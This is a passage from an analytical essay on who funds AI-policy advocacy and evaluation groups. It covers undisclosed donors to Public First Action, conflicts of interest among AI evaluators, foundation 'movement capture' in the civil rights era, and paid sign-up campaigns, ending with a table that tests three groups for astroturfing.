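Public First Action's secrecy makes the accusation harder to answer. By the November election the group had passed far more to its super PACs than the $5.5 million Transformer counted in April. Koltai found these transfers in FEC filings:

| Super PAC | Received from Public First Action |
|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million |
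| Public First | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$24.3 million** |

If the group kept to Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections, all $24.3 million came from other, unnamed donors.

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on donors. Its spokesperson said the group was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. That doesn't explain why voters shouldn't know who funds Public First Action.

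Leading the Future's super PAC discloses its donors' names, but the names aren't always informative. According to Transformer, the AI company Perplexity may not spend on federal elections itself because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

A better argument for secrecy than the one Public First Action gave is that disclosure can expose donors to reprisals. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled for this reason that Alabama couldn't force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its list of members. An OpenAI employee who funds attacks on candidates supported by the company's president might also face reprisals. But this argument is weaker for someone rich enough to give millions, and the Court has since upheld disclosure rules for election spending.

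Secrecy also hurts the donors' cause. By the end of June, more than three-quarters of the group's money had come from donors other than Anthropic. But only Anthropic's gifts are public, so people assume that it pays for nearly everything, and Citation Needed calls it the network's chief funder. Naming the largest of the other donors might show that support for AI safeguards extends well beyond one company. It might also show that many of them own Anthropic shares, which would make the critics partly right.

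### What separation can and cannot achieve

Research groups can separate themselves from politics legally, financially and by limiting what their staff do. To separate legally, they put research in a 501(c)(3) and lobbying in a 501(c)(4), with different boards and accounts. This keeps the charity within tax law and prevents campaign managers from directing research, but it does little to reduce suspicion if the same people fund both.

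Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of 12 research organisations that includes METR. He writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether people would trust a similar arrangement for testing oil companies. The comparison is partly fair, though an oil company's charity has less reason to warn that the company's products could cause a catastrophe.

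Financial separation is more effective because it removes a funder's power to punish an unwelcome result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and says that pooled or government funding would be better. A pool would stop any one company from cutting off an evaluator, but it may do less to reassure the public if Besley and colleagues' result carries over.

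The rules on personal ties have gaps too. Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's standard does not cover recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A donor with $50 million in Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest even without giving anything to a candidate. Selling the shares might therefore do more for the credibility of a research grant than staying out of elections.

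Many research groups are based in California, which generally bars employers from controlling employees' political activities, so they can't simply forbid political gifts by their staff. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published everything about its staff's conflicts of interest. It could ask the same about political gifts, and assign someone else to a test when the answer is yes.

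Complete separation would help with undecided people, especially if another laboratory with different funders could repeat the tests, but it wouldn't satisfy a critic who wants no regulation at all. Careful methods alone may not be enough, because the doctors in Kesselheim's study distrusted even rigorous trials when a company had paid for them.

### What foundations did to the civil rights movement

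Researchers need people to believe their results. An activist group needs members who would act without pay and who have some say in its goals. Donors can weaken both, as historians and sociologists have found in the American civil rights movement.

Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to Black organisations in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986). Most of the money came after mass protest had begun, and it went mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff, partly because funders wanted an alternative to more disruptive groups. Professional organisations helped to defend and enforce the new civil rights laws. Protest was declining for other reasons, but the grants did little to sustain it and may have sped up the decline.

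Megan Ming Francis found a stronger effect in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), which draws on letters and internal records from the 1920s and 1930s. The NAACP's priority was fighting lynching and mob violence, but it needed money, and the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, was willing to pay for legal work with other aims. Over several years of negotiation, the NAACP moved towards a campaign against segregated education. Francis calls this "movement capture", in which a funder uses a poorer organisation's need for money to change its agenda.

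That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, so a captured movement can still achieve a great deal. The NAACP's lawyers also had their own reasons to attack segregation in the courts. Francis objects that protection from violence, which many Black Americans needed more urgently, lost attention and resources. Nobody can say what the NAACP would have achieved if it had kept its original priority.

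AI safety donors are in a different position because they began giving before there was a mass movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is easier than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support, but the local groups clearly have support that AI safety groups lack.

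Those local groups would be the easiest to capture. They are short of money and have the volunteers that AI safety donors lack. A donor could offer $200,000 to a residents' group fighting a data centre if it also campaigned for outside audits of AI models. The group might gladly accept, and some members might come to care about audits. But if its leaders spent their time on audits while residents still worried about water and electricity, members would have less reason to turn up.

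### Campaigns that pay to find supporters

Companies have long paid consultants to organise citizens. Edward Walker found in *Grassroots for Hire* (2014) that around 40% of the 500 largest US companies appeared on these consultants' client lists. The consultants usually recruit real people who already agree with the client, concentrating on those who are already politically active. According to Walker, campaigns work better when participants have their own reasons to take part and the sponsor is open about its role. A campaign that hides its sponsor risks a scandal that discredits the people who sincerely supported it.

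Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy group, announced in February 2026 that it had more than 500,000 supporters. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), the group called them "grassroots advocates" and said it had found them through online petitions and digital outreach. It said they were phoning congressional offices and writing letters, but not giving money.

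Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that advertisements asking people to sign up had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March. If these produced nearly all the names, each name cost little more than $1. A valid signature for a ballot measure costs about nine times as much on average, and officials check it. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash in August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). That would pay for more than 40 million names at the same price, though the price would rise long before the list grew that large. The size of the list therefore reflects the group's budget more than public opinion.

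Some of the advertisements were also so vague that someone who wanted strict federal rules could have signed up by mistake. One said that Congress "must act now", and others called for a national standard, without mentioning that the group's allies had supported efforts to override state AI laws. The group gave supporters a letter to send to legislators, asking them to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

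The list may still be useful to the industry. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which graded candidates and organised supporters to contact Congress. Few of those supporters became serious organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the crypto industry's demands as the wishes of a few executives.

### Testing for astroturfing on both sides

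Paying for advertisements or staff doesn't make a campaign fake, since nearly every movement needs some money. To tell whether a donor is supporting a movement or has hired a crowd, it helps to know who decides what the campaign asks for, who discloses the money, and who would carry on without pay.

| Group | Who decides | What the public knows about the money | Evidence of unpaid support |
|---|---|---|---|
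| Build American AI | Its leaders; no sign that people on the list have a vote | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025; need not name donors | Calls and letters, by its own account |
| Public First Action | Its leaders; Anthropic listed policies it wanted | $40 million from Anthropic; most other donors unnamed | Little |
| Guardrails Alliance | Its leaders, with tech workers and unions among its backers | The super PAC names donors; the 501(c)(4) need not | Some OpenAI staff promised their own money |

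Build American AI does badly on all three questions. Its supporters are probably real people, but it built its list of them mainly through paid advertisements and described that list as evidence of a grassroots movement. This fits the definition of astroturfing fairly well.

Public First Action does almost as badly, though it has mostly acted as an ordinary lobbying and campaign group and hasn't based its case on a list of activists. It comes closest to astroturfing when it claims to speak for the public against "Big Tech" while concealing most of its donors. Transformer pointed out that the one donor it had disclosed, Anthropic, was a huge technology company. Polls show that most people want safeguards, so the group's claim about public opinion is accurate, but the public has no control over the group.

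Guardrails Alliance has better evidence of support from people acting on their own initiative. OpenAI staff who objected to their president's political donations had reason to fear for their careers. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, Johnston reports. Still, two professional political operatives founded the alliance, and backing from unions doesn't mean union members choose its targets.

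PauseAI's 300 protesters are a small group, but they turned up in person. A donor could make the group look larger by paying for sign-up advertisements like Build American AI's, and it could soon have half a million names too. Funding volunteer training, legal advice and insurance would lead to a less impressive number, but would help people do what they already wanted to do.

Donors could also match members' subscriptions, so that a group's income depended partly on keeping its members, and they could publish every large gift. They would have to let the members choose their own demands, including ones the donors dislike. Giving members that choice conflicts with the lesson of the marriage and cannabis campaigns, where a single clear demand made it easier to win. A local group might take the money and decide that electricity prices matter more than extinction. Donors who couldn't accept that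 would do better to hire lobbyists, who claim to speak only for their clients.
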